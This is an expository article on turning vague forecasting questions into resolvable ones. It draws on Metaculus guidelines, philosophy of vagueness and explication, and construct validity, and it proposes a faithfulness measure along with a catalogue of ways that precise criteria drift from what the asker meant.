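# Training language models to turn vague questions into resolvable ones

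## Vague questions, resolvable questions and why models are asked to convert them

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events that no statistical model can settle alone, such as elections, wars and court rulings. Pundits predict such events in words, while forecasters give a probability and are scored on it once the outcome is known. Scoring requires a question whose answer everyone will accept after the date has passed, and many of the most important questions don't meet that requirement. For example, two people who watched the same year of events might well disagree about whether a government had gone after the press.

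The original question is the one a person wants answered, before anyone rewrites it. A resolvable question is one whose answer a stated rule can settle later, so that two careful people would agree on it. An operationalization is a resolvable question that a forecaster offers in place of an original one, and the word also refers to the act of writing it. People have long written operationalizations by hand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write resolvable questions by the thousand, but it is not obvious that they can convert a person's question without changing what that person wanted to know.

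### The parts of a forecasting question

Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people submit probabilities and build up a track record, publishes its conventions in some detail. Each question has a title, such as "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?", and resolution criteria, which specify the events, dates and sources that settle the answer. Good criteria name a source, such as a statistics office, and a deadline. A resolver, the person, panel or model that decides how a question came out, then checks the facts against the criteria. On Metaculus only the administrators may resolve questions, although they hand the decision to a named individual or group for a few unusually important ones. The unemployment question resolved No because the rate dropped below 5% before the deadline.

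Most questions also have a background section, but the criteria take precedence where the two conflict. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract for the sake of fairness. If two forecasters read the same text diligently but interpret it differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The pooled forecast also suffers, since it averages answers to different questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* therefore tell writers to define terms to the point of pedantry, name a fallback in case the source stops publishing, and think through odd cases in advance. The site also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve.

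Even so, a question's criteria sometimes cannot settle it. The question is then annulled, which means it is cancelled and nobody receives a score. Metaculus reserves annulment for cases where what happened is clear but the question's writer failed to provide for it. When the facts remain unclear, the administrators resolve the question as Ambiguous, again without scores.

A question can look precise but still be too vague to resolve. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, any restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mostly of cultured animal product for under $100. The bet specified a deadline and a price, but not what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, this made it unclear near the end of 2021 how to settle the bet, and an arbiter had to tighten the terms after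 the fact.

Researchers commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70% probability to an event that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

### The clarity test

Decision analysis, the discipline of structuring hard choices under uncertainty, has an old method for telling in advance whether a question is precise enough, called the clarity test or clairvoyant test. In 1988 Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant with access to all future newspapers and the readings of every instrument. Howard considered an event clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred without first asking what you meant. In later teaching he added the important detail that the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity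 but has no judgment, so she can count arrests but cannot tell you whether they amount to repression.

Metaculus uses the same test, which it names after the political scientist Philip Tetlock, and gives examples of questions that don't easily pass it. One is "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", because governments now rarely declare war and prefer to talk about special military operations. Another is whether the United States will decline as a world power. For this, the guidelines recommend asking several precise questions together: whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt will pass 200% of GDP. The aim is to cover several aspects of decline, which is more modest than finding a single precise question equivalent to it.

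Consider an invented case. A newspaper editor asks, "Will country A's government crack down on the press next year?" The clairvoyant would have to ask what she meant by a crackdown. Three candidate operationalizations, equally invented, would spare her the trouble:

- Will a named press-freedom organization count at least ten journalists in jail in country A on December 1 of next year, up from four this year?
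- Will country A fall ten or more places in next year's edition of a named press-freedom ranking?
- Will country A's parliament pass a law, by December 31 of next year, that obliges news outlets to hold a government license?

Once the organization and the ranking are specified, the clairvoyant could answer each of these questions from a newspaper. Her three answers might differ, because a government can jail reporters under existing laws and a country can fall in a ranking because others improved.

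A real pair comes from the AI Forecasting Dictionary, an open-source collection of standard definitions for questions about AI. People who study the future of AI have long argued over whether there will be a "slow take-off", which roughly means that AI transforms the world over years rather than in a sudden leap. "Will there be a slow take-off?" fails the clarity test. The Dictionary offers a version based on economic growth: will world output double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year? The idea is that a gradual transformation would produce fast growth before explosive growth. Metaculus hosts this question too, and at one point its forecasters put the chance of yes at 57%. A similar question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), drops the comparison with a one-year doubling and sets a deadline of 2050. Its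 forecast stood at 43%, so two questions about much the same economic quantity can draw noticeably different forecasts.

The Dictionary treats the doubling question as important and concrete, but so far off that ordinary forecasting methods may not help with it. It therefore adds a third question: by the end of 2020, will there be a program for the video game StarCraft II that is as strong as DeepMind's AlphaStar and used less than $10,000 of computing? Forecasters could easily handle this question, but the Dictionary acknowledges that it is only tangentially related to the original uncertainty.

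### Why automation is attractive

The Dictionary reports that writing a single question can take many hours and expresses doubt that anyone could write enough of them that way. Its estimate starts from AI Impacts, a research group with roughly 140 articles in its archive. If that is a tenth of what the group would need for its mission, and each article holds between 1 and 30 uncertain claims, forecasters would face between 1,400 and 42,000 uncertainties, each of which could be operationalized in many ways. Even the low figure is nearly three times the roughly 500 questions that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, got through in four years. The "tenth" is a guess, and the Dictionary concedes that the list could be pruned to the questions that matter most. To reduce the work, it proposes defining a term such as "automatable" once, with examples and counterexamples, so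 that every later writer can cite the definition.

Language models offered another possible remedy and also created a new demand. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer requests. A web-research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for forecasting. The model can search a dated news archive, open an article it has found, or run a short piece of code, and each result is added to the text it uses to choose its next step. Finally, it gives a probability for each outcome.

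Such an agent improves through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts the same task several times, a rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. Ye and colleagues based the reward mainly on the Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and compared each attempt with the average of its group. The Brier score suits this purpose because a forecaster minimizes it, on average, by stating exactly the probability the evidence supports. On 230 later events, the trained agent had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.731 for the untrained model. These values are higher because the score here adds up errors over several possible outcomes.

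The reward can be based on people's evaluations of a model's answers instead of events in the world. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Forecasting agents need many questions for both training and testing. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that this is because the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but the observed outcome is only a single yes or no. Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% every time expects a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. On any single question, chance affects the scores far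 more than that difference of 0.01. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice the typical error from chance only after roughly 340 independent questions.

People do not write questions at that rate, at least not for training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, list further drawbacks of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. These questions lean heavily toward American politics, and most are yes-or-no, so a model with bad reasoning still has a good chance of a reward. Chandak and colleagues instead used models to turn 248,321 news articles into 52,183 questions. Others have taken a similar approach on a smaller scale. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses 8,041 questions built from news events, and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses 287 that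 an automated workflow wrote and resolved.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has also sought such tools. It planned to spend around $8–10 million through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. The request included automated question generation, for training and evaluating AI forecasters, and automated question decomposition, which would break a prompt such as "What will be the overall effect of X?" into subquestions about things one can measure and forecast. Coefficient Giving called decomposition central to finding forecastable stand-ins for questions that matter to decisions but are too vague as they are. Proposals were due on February 6, 2026. Later that month, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned.

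### Resolvable, but not what was asked

Question generation and question decomposition share much of their technique, but only decomposition starts from a question someone already has. One of the sample questions from Chandak and colleagues concerns whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by July 17, 2025. It was written from a *Guardian* live blog that already contained the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko. Since no reader's question about Ukraine lay behind it, it only had to resolve cleanly, avoid giving away its answer and take some skill to forecast. A question that stands in for someone's original question must also capture what that person wanted to know, and a clean resolution is no evidence that it does.

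Human question writers know that resolution criteria can fail to match the question they are meant to settle. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria, which it describes as more art than science. It also includes checking whether forecasters are supposed to predict what a particular source will publish or the truth that the source approximates. Mismatches still occur despite these checks, and a contributor to the online discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says it is not uncommon on Metaculus for the official answer to differ from the fairly clear everyday one on a point that most people would agree is a technicality.

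Sometimes a resolvable question differs from the vague one by much more than a technicality. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests a clearer one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The second question is clearer, but a reader who feared collapse would learn little from the score, because a state can be unfree and very stable.

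The editor asking about country A could do no better. Next year the government might jail nobody new and pass no law, but have friendly businessmen buy the three largest newspapers and dismiss their political staff, while the ranking moves by two places. All three of her operationalizations would clearly resolve No, but she would say that the crackdown had happened. The operationalizations would be resolvable without capturing what she had asked.

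## What it means for a precise question to ask the same thing

Whether an operationalization captures the original question depends on what that question settled and what it left open. The editor's question about country A leaves things open in several ways, all of which people ordinarily call vague. Philosophers of language use "vague" only for terms with borderline cases, and they distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and underspecification. The distinction matters when rewriting a question because the editor can clear up an ambiguity by saying what she meant, but a borderline case may have no answer for her to report.

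### Vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose the police in country A detain four reporters for a weekend and release them without charge. Someone could know every fact about the detentions and still be unable to say whether they were a crackdown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1902 that such uncertainty comes from the speaker's indeterminate habits of language and not from anyone's ignorance. Better evidence helps only when the answer is definite but unknown. If country A hid its prison records, for example, outsiders would not know how many journalists it held, but an inspector could find out.

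An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. "Government" can mean the cabinet or the whole state, including provincial prosecutors. If a provincial prosecutor jails twenty reporters against the cabinet's wishes, the answer to the editor's question is yes if "government" means the whole state and no if it means the cabinet. The editor can say which meaning she had in mind, but she can't make a vague term precise that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, and listeners would take the speaker to be adapting the word for a special purpose. An editor who announces that a crackdown means ten jailed journalists is likewise introducing a convention.

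Underspecification is the absence of a detail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a man with three sisters says he will visit one of them without saying which. His sentence has a single clear meaning, and a visit to any of the three would make it true. The editor's question similarly leaves out the means of the crackdown, so arrests, closures and punitive tax inspections could all make the answer yes. A rewriter who adds "by jailing journalists" has narrowed the question. Other gaps need filling, such as the time zone in which the year ends, and the setting often shows how. If a customer orders filet mignon without mentioning cooking, a waiter who brings it raw has misunderstood the order, but a butcher who hands it over raw has understood it correctly.

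The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, separates the three with invented predicates for whole numbers:

- A number is *nice₁* if it is greater than 15 and not *nice₁* if it is less than 13. No rule covers 13, 14 and 15, so the predicate is vague.
- *Nice₂* has two competing definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14". The number 15 therefore gets both verdicts, and the predicate is ambiguous.
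- *Nice₃* means "greater than 15" and nothing else. It covers infinitely many numbers without singling one out, which makes it general but perfectly precise.

### Admissible precisifications

A precisification is a way of making a vague term precise. It is admissible if it leaves the clear cases unchanged. Fine describes settling the borderline cases in this way as extending the term's meaning rather than changing it. There are usually many ways to settle them. For example, the rule for *nice₁* leaves three numbers undecided, so it can be completed in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, or in four if a larger number must never be less nice than a smaller one.

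A real word like "crackdown" can have many precisifications. Suppose the editor is sure that two new jailings would not be a crackdown and that twenty would. The threshold could then be any number from 3 to 20, which gives 18 precisifications. If the writer must also decide whether to count each of bloggers, foreign correspondents and people held overnight, there are 18 × 8 = 144, and the meaning of "crackdown" doesn't favor any one of them.

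Admissible precisifications must also respect the logical relations between terms, which Fine calls penumbral connections. A blob on the border of pink and red may count as either once someone sharpens the words, but not as both. The same constraint applies to related forecasting questions. Suppose the editor also asks whether the government will leave the press alone. If one writer sharpens "crack down" to mean ten jailings and another sharpens "leave alone" to mean passing no new press law, both questions could resolve yes in the same year, even though the editor's original questions could not both be answered yes.

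On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it completely precise. If the government jails two hundred reporters and shuts every private newspaper, the editor's answer is yes before anyone has picked a threshold. The choice of threshold matters only in years when admissible thresholds give different answers. Epistemicists instead hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot know. A question writer doesn't need to take sides, because on either view research cannot reveal where the line for "crackdown" falls.

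All three of the editor's candidate operationalizations could miss the sale of the newspapers to friendly businessmen, which she regards as a clear case of a crackdown. By this standard, none of them is an admissible precisification of her word, and lowering the threshold from ten journalists to eight would not help.

That standard may be too strict, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also want a precise version of a vague term to be simple and useful, and that the best balance sometimes reverses the verdict on a few clear cases. A writer who accepts this needs to explain how much reversal is too much.

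### Explication and the change-of-subject objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the best-known attempt at such an account. He called the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one "explication". In the definition that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap asks for informal explanations and examples first, to make the old concept as clear as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, illustrates the step with the logician Alfred Tarski, who set out to define "true" as applied to sentences and left "true friend" aside. Carnap then judged the replacement by four standards, each a matter of degree:

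- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern its use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps to state general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three standards allow.

Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature, as read from a thermometer. The two usually agree, and temperature also appears in simple physical laws. Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted" between the old concept and its replacement. For instance, biologists had good reason to stop counting whales as fish, although they had been clear cases of fish in ordinary speech.

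How much difference is acceptable depends on the purpose. Mark Pinder's *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (2018) draws on a distinction by Jonah Schupbach. A scientist puts fruitfulness first and keeps the new concept as similar to the old one as that allows, while someone trying to understand the old concept reverses those priorities. Similarly, a program that produces training questions can sacrifice similarity for clean resolution, but one that converts the editor's question has to put similarity first.

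In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Pinder reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. To solve a puzzle about a concept, one must show which step in the puzzling argument fails, or why its odd conclusion is acceptable, and explain why things had seemed otherwise.
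2. Such puzzles arise because an everyday concept serves several purposes at once.
3. A concept designed for science serves narrower purposes.
4. The puzzle therefore no longer arises once the scientific concept has replaced the everyday one.
5. Making a puzzle disappear in this way does not explain it, so the replacement has changed the subject.

A plate can feel warm to one person and cold to another. If they disagree about its temperature, at least one of them is wrong. But that doesn't explain the original puzzle of why neither seemed wrong about whether it was warm.

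Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that imprecise language had produced many traditional problems, so we lose nothing of value when they disappear. Patrick Maher defends explication but found the analogy misplaced, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the everyday concept itself.

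Maher's point also applies to the editor. If she only wants to know how many lawyers to retain for jailed reporters, asking how many will be jailed is more useful, and she loses nothing by dropping the word "crackdown". But that question is too narrow if she wants to know whether the government will go after the press by whatever means.

Pinder concludes that much depends on whether the old concept stays in use. In a full explication, the new concept replaces the old one, and the objection that this changes the subject is often right. In a partial explication, people keep both concepts and can argue from one to the other. They might establish something about the precise concept, check how well the two have matched elsewhere, and then ask whether the same reasoning holds for the vague one. A forecasting platform whose criteria override everything else fully replaces the old concept, at least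 for scoring. The explication is partial if an adviser gives the editor a forecast of the jail count together with her original question and an explanation of how they differ. Strawson thought that most of the clarification came from such explanations anyway.

The dispute continues in conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy that studies how to assess and improve concepts. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe how Herman Cappelen generalized Strawson's worry to any proposal that gives an existing word a new meaning. The worry is that such a proposal may produce excellent answers, but to new questions. One response is that replacing a concept need not change the topic. Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, models a topic as a way of dividing possible worlds into groups, with two worlds in the same group if they are alike in everything the topic covers. A statement is on topic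 if the worlds where it is true make up one or more whole groups. For example, "it is raining" is on the topic of the weather, but "aliens invade" is not.

Whether an answer is on topic depends on which question people are discussing. A child who asks "What is a planet?" for a school worksheet wants to know how people use the word now, so a new definition would not help. An astronomer who asked the same thing in the 2006 debate over Pluto wanted to discuss how to use the word from then on, so a new definition was a proper answer. An answer can also be on topic but bad, as in Kocurek's example of answering the question of where to eat by proposing dinner inside an active volcano.

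Belleri (2021) makes a similar distinction between inquiries that permit a change of meaning from the start and inquiries that do not. The editor asked the child's kind of question. Someone who offers her a jail count has turned it into the astronomer's kind without saying so, and she may not have agreed to that. Even if she did agree, *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises the worry that a reformer can stay on the subject and still leave the original problem unsolved.

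### Measuring a thing or something correlated with it

Psychologists faced this problem in practice when they tried to test for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. A test might predict some behavior well without measuring the trait it is named after. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a trait a construct and asked what evidence would show that a test measures it. Their simplest example is hunger. A researcher can record the hours since an animal last ate, but if hunger means the body's need for food, that number is not the same as hunger, because the need also depends on how much energy the animal has used.

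In another example, a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation.) That figure is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by checking where their predictions differ. If the test measures ambition, for instance, high scorers shouldn't sweat in the same pattern under a financial threat, and scores should be related to career goals.

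A count of jailed journalists may have risen during most past crackdowns on the press in country A, but that doesn't show that the count measures crackdowns. It might also rise in a general wave of arrests that includes some reporters. The informative cases are those in which arrests and press crackdowns don't coincide, such as a year of mass arrests that spares the newspapers or a year in which the newspapers change hands and nobody goes to jail. Cronbach and Meehl also observed that a counselor often has to predict behavior in situations where nobody has checked the correlation. Forecasters have the same problem when a government uses methods it has not used before.

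Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state a test's degree of validity as definitely as possible, rather than just declare that it "is valid". Researchers should likewise state how well each operationalization captures the original question, since almost all miss something.

### A working measure of faithfulness

Schupbach's research, which Pinder describes, suggests a way to measure the match. He tested whether a formula for the strength of an explanation agreed with people's ordinary sense of it. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns with known contents, and after each draw they rated how well each urn would explain the results so far. Schupbach compared their ratings with the values from several formulas, and his preferred one came closest on average. A similar test for the editor's question would compare her verdicts on many possible futures with the answers that the resolution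 criteria would give.

The faithfulness of an operationalization is the probability, over possible futures, that it resolves the way the asker would answer the original question once the facts were in. Its complement is the probability of disagreement, which has two parts. In a false no, the operationalization resolves no where the asker would say yes. In a false yes, it resolves yes where she would say no. So:

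disagreement = P(false no) + P(false yes), and faithfulness = 1 − disagreement.

Suppose the editor would say that a crackdown had happened in 40% of the futures open to country A. The jailed-journalist question resolves yes in 75% of those futures and in 10% of the rest. Out of 100 equally likely futures, this gives:

| | Resolves yes | Resolves no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor would say yes | 30 | 10 (false no) | 40 |
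| Editor would say no | 6 (false yes) | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

A well-informed forecaster would give the operationalization a probability of 36%, only four points below the 40% for the original question. Yet the two questions have different answers in 16 futures out of 100, so the operationalization's faithfulness is 84%. Those 16 futures consist of 10 false noes and 6 false yeses, which shift the probability in opposite directions and largely cancel, leaving a gap of only 10 − 6 = 4 points.

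Close probabilities are therefore very weak evidence that two questions are the same. Questions with probabilities of 40% and 36% could resolve differently in as few as 4% of futures or, if they never both resolved yes, as many as 76%. Even identical probabilities would not show that the questions are the same. A question about rainfall on another continent might also have a probability of exactly 40%. If it were unrelated to the press in country A, it would resolve differently from the editor's question in 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of futures, three times as often as the jail count would.

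A high faithfulness score can also mislead. A question that always resolved no would match the editor's answer in 60% of futures, so the jail count's 84% is less impressive than it sounds. If crackdowns had only a 3% chance, the question that always resolved no would score 97%. It is therefore better to report missed crackdowns and false yes answers separately. The jail count misses a quarter of the crackdowns (10 of 40), and one in six of its yes answers is false (6 of 36).

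The score depends on the country as well as the wording. The same jail count would be more faithful where governments usually arrest their critics than where they usually buy them out, so two forecasters with different views of country A could reasonably disagree about the score. Faithfulness is also different from the value of information, which is how much the count would be expected to reduce the editor's uncertainty about a crackdown.

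### When the asker's meaning is unsettled, changes or is not shared

The measure assumes that the asker has a definite answer for every possible future, but often she doesn't. Suppose the editor's answer would be a clear yes in 30% of futures, a clear no in 50%, and borderline in the remaining 20%. If an operationalization gives the wrong answer in 7% of futures, all of them clear cases, its disagreement is between 7% and 27%, depending on how one counts the borderline cases. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing a single number within it.

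Another approach treats the unsettled threshold as random. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, draws the cut-off for "tall" from a bell curve centered on 180 centimeters with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimeters then counts as tall half the time, and a man of 190 centimeters almost always. If the editor is equally likely to say yes or no in the 20% of futures that are borderline, no operationalization can match her in more than half of them on average. The highest possible faithfulness is then 90%.

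The editor may also change her mind when she reads the precise version. She may realize that she needs to decide whether to pull her reporters out, and that this depends on the risk of jail. Specification drift is a change of meaning that the asker has not approved, so there is no drift once she knowingly accepts the jail count. But the old and new questions still have different answers in 16% of futures, so anyone who reports the result should make clear which question it answers.

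Such a change of mind can be an improvement. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt, and later trusted the readings over their own sensations. By then different observers could agree on the readings, the readings had revealed regularities such as stable melting points, and physicists could explain why mercury expands. The editor would need comparable support for a jail count before trusting it over her own judgment about crackdowns. But she may accept the count merely because it looks official. One way to check is to describe the year in which the newspapers change hands and ask whether she is content with "no" as the answer. Reviewers can use such descriptions, called scenario probes, more systematically.

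Two people can also use the same words to ask different questions. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Suppose a lawyer uses the editor's wording but counts only coercion by the state. If 8 of the editor's 10 false noes are futures in which friendly businessmen buy the newspapers, the lawyer would also answer no in all 8. The jail count would then differ from his answer in only 2 + 6 = 8% of futures, making it 92% faithful to his question and 84% faithful to hers.

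A single approved version could hide this difference. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) argues that accounts of how a topic survives a change of meaning make people more likely to overlook disputes that are only about words. The editor and the lawyer might later argue about whether the crackdown had happened while agreeing on every fact. It would be safer to write two operationalizations, or to state whose meaning the single one follows.

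### Who must approve a conversion

The asker's own verdicts define faithfulness, so neither the writer nor the resolver can approve a conversion on her behalf. A specialist on country A can confirm that a press-freedom organization publishes its count on time, and a platform's administrator can confirm that the criteria are resolvable, but neither knows whether the editor would count a forced sale as a crackdown.

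The editor doesn't need to decide everything. The writer can fill in routine details from the context and list them for her to correct. If a word is ambiguous, the writer has to ask which meaning she intended unless the context makes it obvious, because the most common meaning may not be the one she intended. If a word is vague, the editor has to decide where to draw the line. The writer can propose a threshold, but should present it as a convention, not as what she meant all along. The editor also has to say at the outset whether she will accept a change of meaning to get a cleaner question.

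The asker's approval of the wording alone is not enough, since she could approve "at least ten journalists in jail" without thinking about newspaper sales. She has to see some of the futures in which the vague and precise questions would have different answers, and accept the errors there. If several people will act on the forecast, each of them needs the same chance, because the editor can't accept a false no on the lawyer's behalf. If a program takes its original question from an old report whose author can't be reached, nobody can give that approval. The program can still estimate what the author would have said, but it should label the result as a new question based on the old one.

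## How a precise question comes to ask something else

A writer has to think of a future in which her question and its precise version get different answers before she can warn the editor about it. Forecasting platforms and betting exchanges have encountered many such cases, often because a careful writer was trying to make a question clearer.

Juan Gil, who used the cultured-meat bet as an example, divides faulty forecasting questions into ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling ones. An ambiguous question isn't clearly specified, so people can reasonably disagree about how it should resolve. A misaligned question doesn't cover what the asker cares about, though it may be clear. An uncompelling question is too dull or unimportant to attract forecasters. A question can have more than one of these faults.

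Specification drift is mostly misalignment, but ambiguity can also lead to drift when a resolver picks a reading the asker would have rejected. Two resolvers may also pick different readings. In February 2026, according to an Associated Press headline in Fortune, the betting exchange Kalshi called the rapper Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo ambiguous, while its rival Polymarket paid out. A writer can also cause drift by trying to avoid dullness, which does not itself change a question's meaning. For example, the writer might replace a faithful question about amendments to country A's broadcasting code with one about whether police will arrest a famous news anchor.

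According to Gil, a misaligned question hurts either the editor or the forecasters, depending on whether the forecasters notice the problem. If they do, they predict what the criteria will yield, and the editor gets a good forecast of something she didn't ask. Forecasters who miss the problem may well predict the crackdown she had in mind and lose points when the question resolves on a technicality.

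### Criteria that miss the intended uncertainty

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, the AI Forecasting Dictionary's advice to question writers, gives a more detailed list of failures. One is underspecification, where the criteria leave out a case that then occurs. Suppose a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software does better in some domains but worse in most. If such an article appears, the resolver must complete the criteria after the event, usually without the asker's help. The question about the jail count for country A has the same kind of gap if it doesn't specify whether house arrest counts. If eight reporters are in cells and five are confined to their homes on December 1, the count reaches ten only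 if the resolver includes house arrest.

In a spurious resolution, an event satisfies the wording of a question but has nothing to do with the reason for asking it. Parallel Forecast adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project, which asked whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life by 2018. Several states claim parts of that sea, so the question was meant to be about armed conflict, but it would also have resolved yes if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat. Similarly, a question about whether a government will nationalize "an AI lab" might resolve yes if the government nationalized Ford to save its car factories, since Ford would still have a division researching self-driving cars. In country A, where four journalists are already in jail, the police could break up a betting ring at a sports daily and lock up six of its staff. That would bring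 the count of jailed journalists to ten and produce a false yes, since there would have been no crackdown on the press.

Sometimes the answer depends mainly on something irrelevant to what the asker wanted to learn. Parallel Forecast calls this a trivial pathway. Its example is the question of when a program without hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. The game is interesting because it requires a program to simulate physics. But few people seemed interested in the yearly contest for such programs, and performance had declined, so the date depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would work on the problem. The editor's question about a licensing law has the same weakness if country A's parliament is about to dissolve for an election. A forecaster who knows the parliamentary calendar can then answer 3% without knowing anything about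 the government's attitude to newspapers.

Badly chosen thresholds also cause problems. The date by which machines can do 100% of jobs may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a few odd occupations, such as underwater basket weaving, might remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. Other thresholds make the answer obvious in advance. Parallel Forecast gives the example of whether the world would invest less than $100 trillion in AI research and development in 2020, when thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been worth asking about. In country A, a threshold of one jailed journalist would probably produce a yes even in a calm year, and one of 500 would produce a no in almost any year.

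The recommended remedy, choosing the threshold that maximizes uncertainty, can itself cause drift. If forecasters expect about six journalists to be in jail, a threshold of six makes the outcome uncertain. But the editor may consider six normal for a year, and a forecast of 50% would then tell her little about the chance of a crackdown.

Rewards can also distort a forecast. Someone who expects the world to end in 2024 has no reason to say so on a forecasting platform, because they couldn't collect the points if they were right. With enough money at stake, traders may even change the outcome. Gil cites a Polymarket question on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. It compared his account's total at the beginning and the end, which was a reasonable measure until someone had a reason to manipulate it. During a live stream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars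 and promised more if he deleted a bunch of tweets. He deleted them, and at least one trader made $30,000.

### Edits that make an answer checkable

Much of the drift in a question's meaning happens because the writer wants something that a resolver can look up. The table shows four common edits to the editor's question about country A and, for each, an invented future in which the edited question would mislead her.

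| Edit | Precise version | Future in which the answers differ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing to what a source counts | The named organization lists at least ten journalists in jail | Police jail thirty bloggers, whom the organization does not list as journalists | False no |
| Requiring official confirmation | The interior ministry confirms that it has closed a newspaper | Police seal three newsrooms and the ministry refuses to comment | False no |
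| Moving the deadline | The arrests happen by June 30 | The arrests begin in September | False no |
| Replacing a state of affairs with an announcement | The president announces a campaign against "foreign-funded media" | The president gives the speech and nothing follows | False yes |

Narrowing a question can change its answer even when the new question is so close to the original that the change looks harmless. In 2006 the betting exchange Betfair asked which party would have more seats in the US Senate after that year's elections. Midas Oracle's *Did BetFair mess the expiry of the 2006 US Senate prediction markets?* collects the arguments that followed. The Democrats took control with the support of two senators who had not run as Democrats, but Betfair counted seats by party label and settled the market as a tie. The blogger Mike Smithson blamed loose rules, partly because Betfair had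 told a customer in writing that one of the two would count as a Democrat. Chris Masse, who ran *Midas Oracle*, replied that having more seats and controlling the Senate had always been different questions. Masse was right about the wording, but people who wanted to know which party would control the Senate still got the wrong answer.

Deadlines and announcements can both distort a question, because large institutions can take months to do what they announce. In *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a pattern it found in questions its own system had written. When a large institution had announced something and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no, because governments, and the European Union in particular, work slowly. In such cases, a precise question that counted the announcement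 would have resolved yes before the institution had done anything, while one that required the act itself within three months would have resolved no even if the institution acted in the fourth.

The first three edits in the table all make a no resolution more likely when added as extra conditions, because each condition can exclude a real crackdown. Suppose again that a crackdown has a 40% chance. The writer requires that a listed source record it, that a ministry confirm it and that all this happen by an early date. If each condition holds in 80% of the crackdowns that met the previous ones, and only a crackdown can meet all three, the chance that the question resolves yes is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%. The question misses about half of all crackdowns, even though no single condition seemed likely to exclude many.

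### The North Korean missile contract

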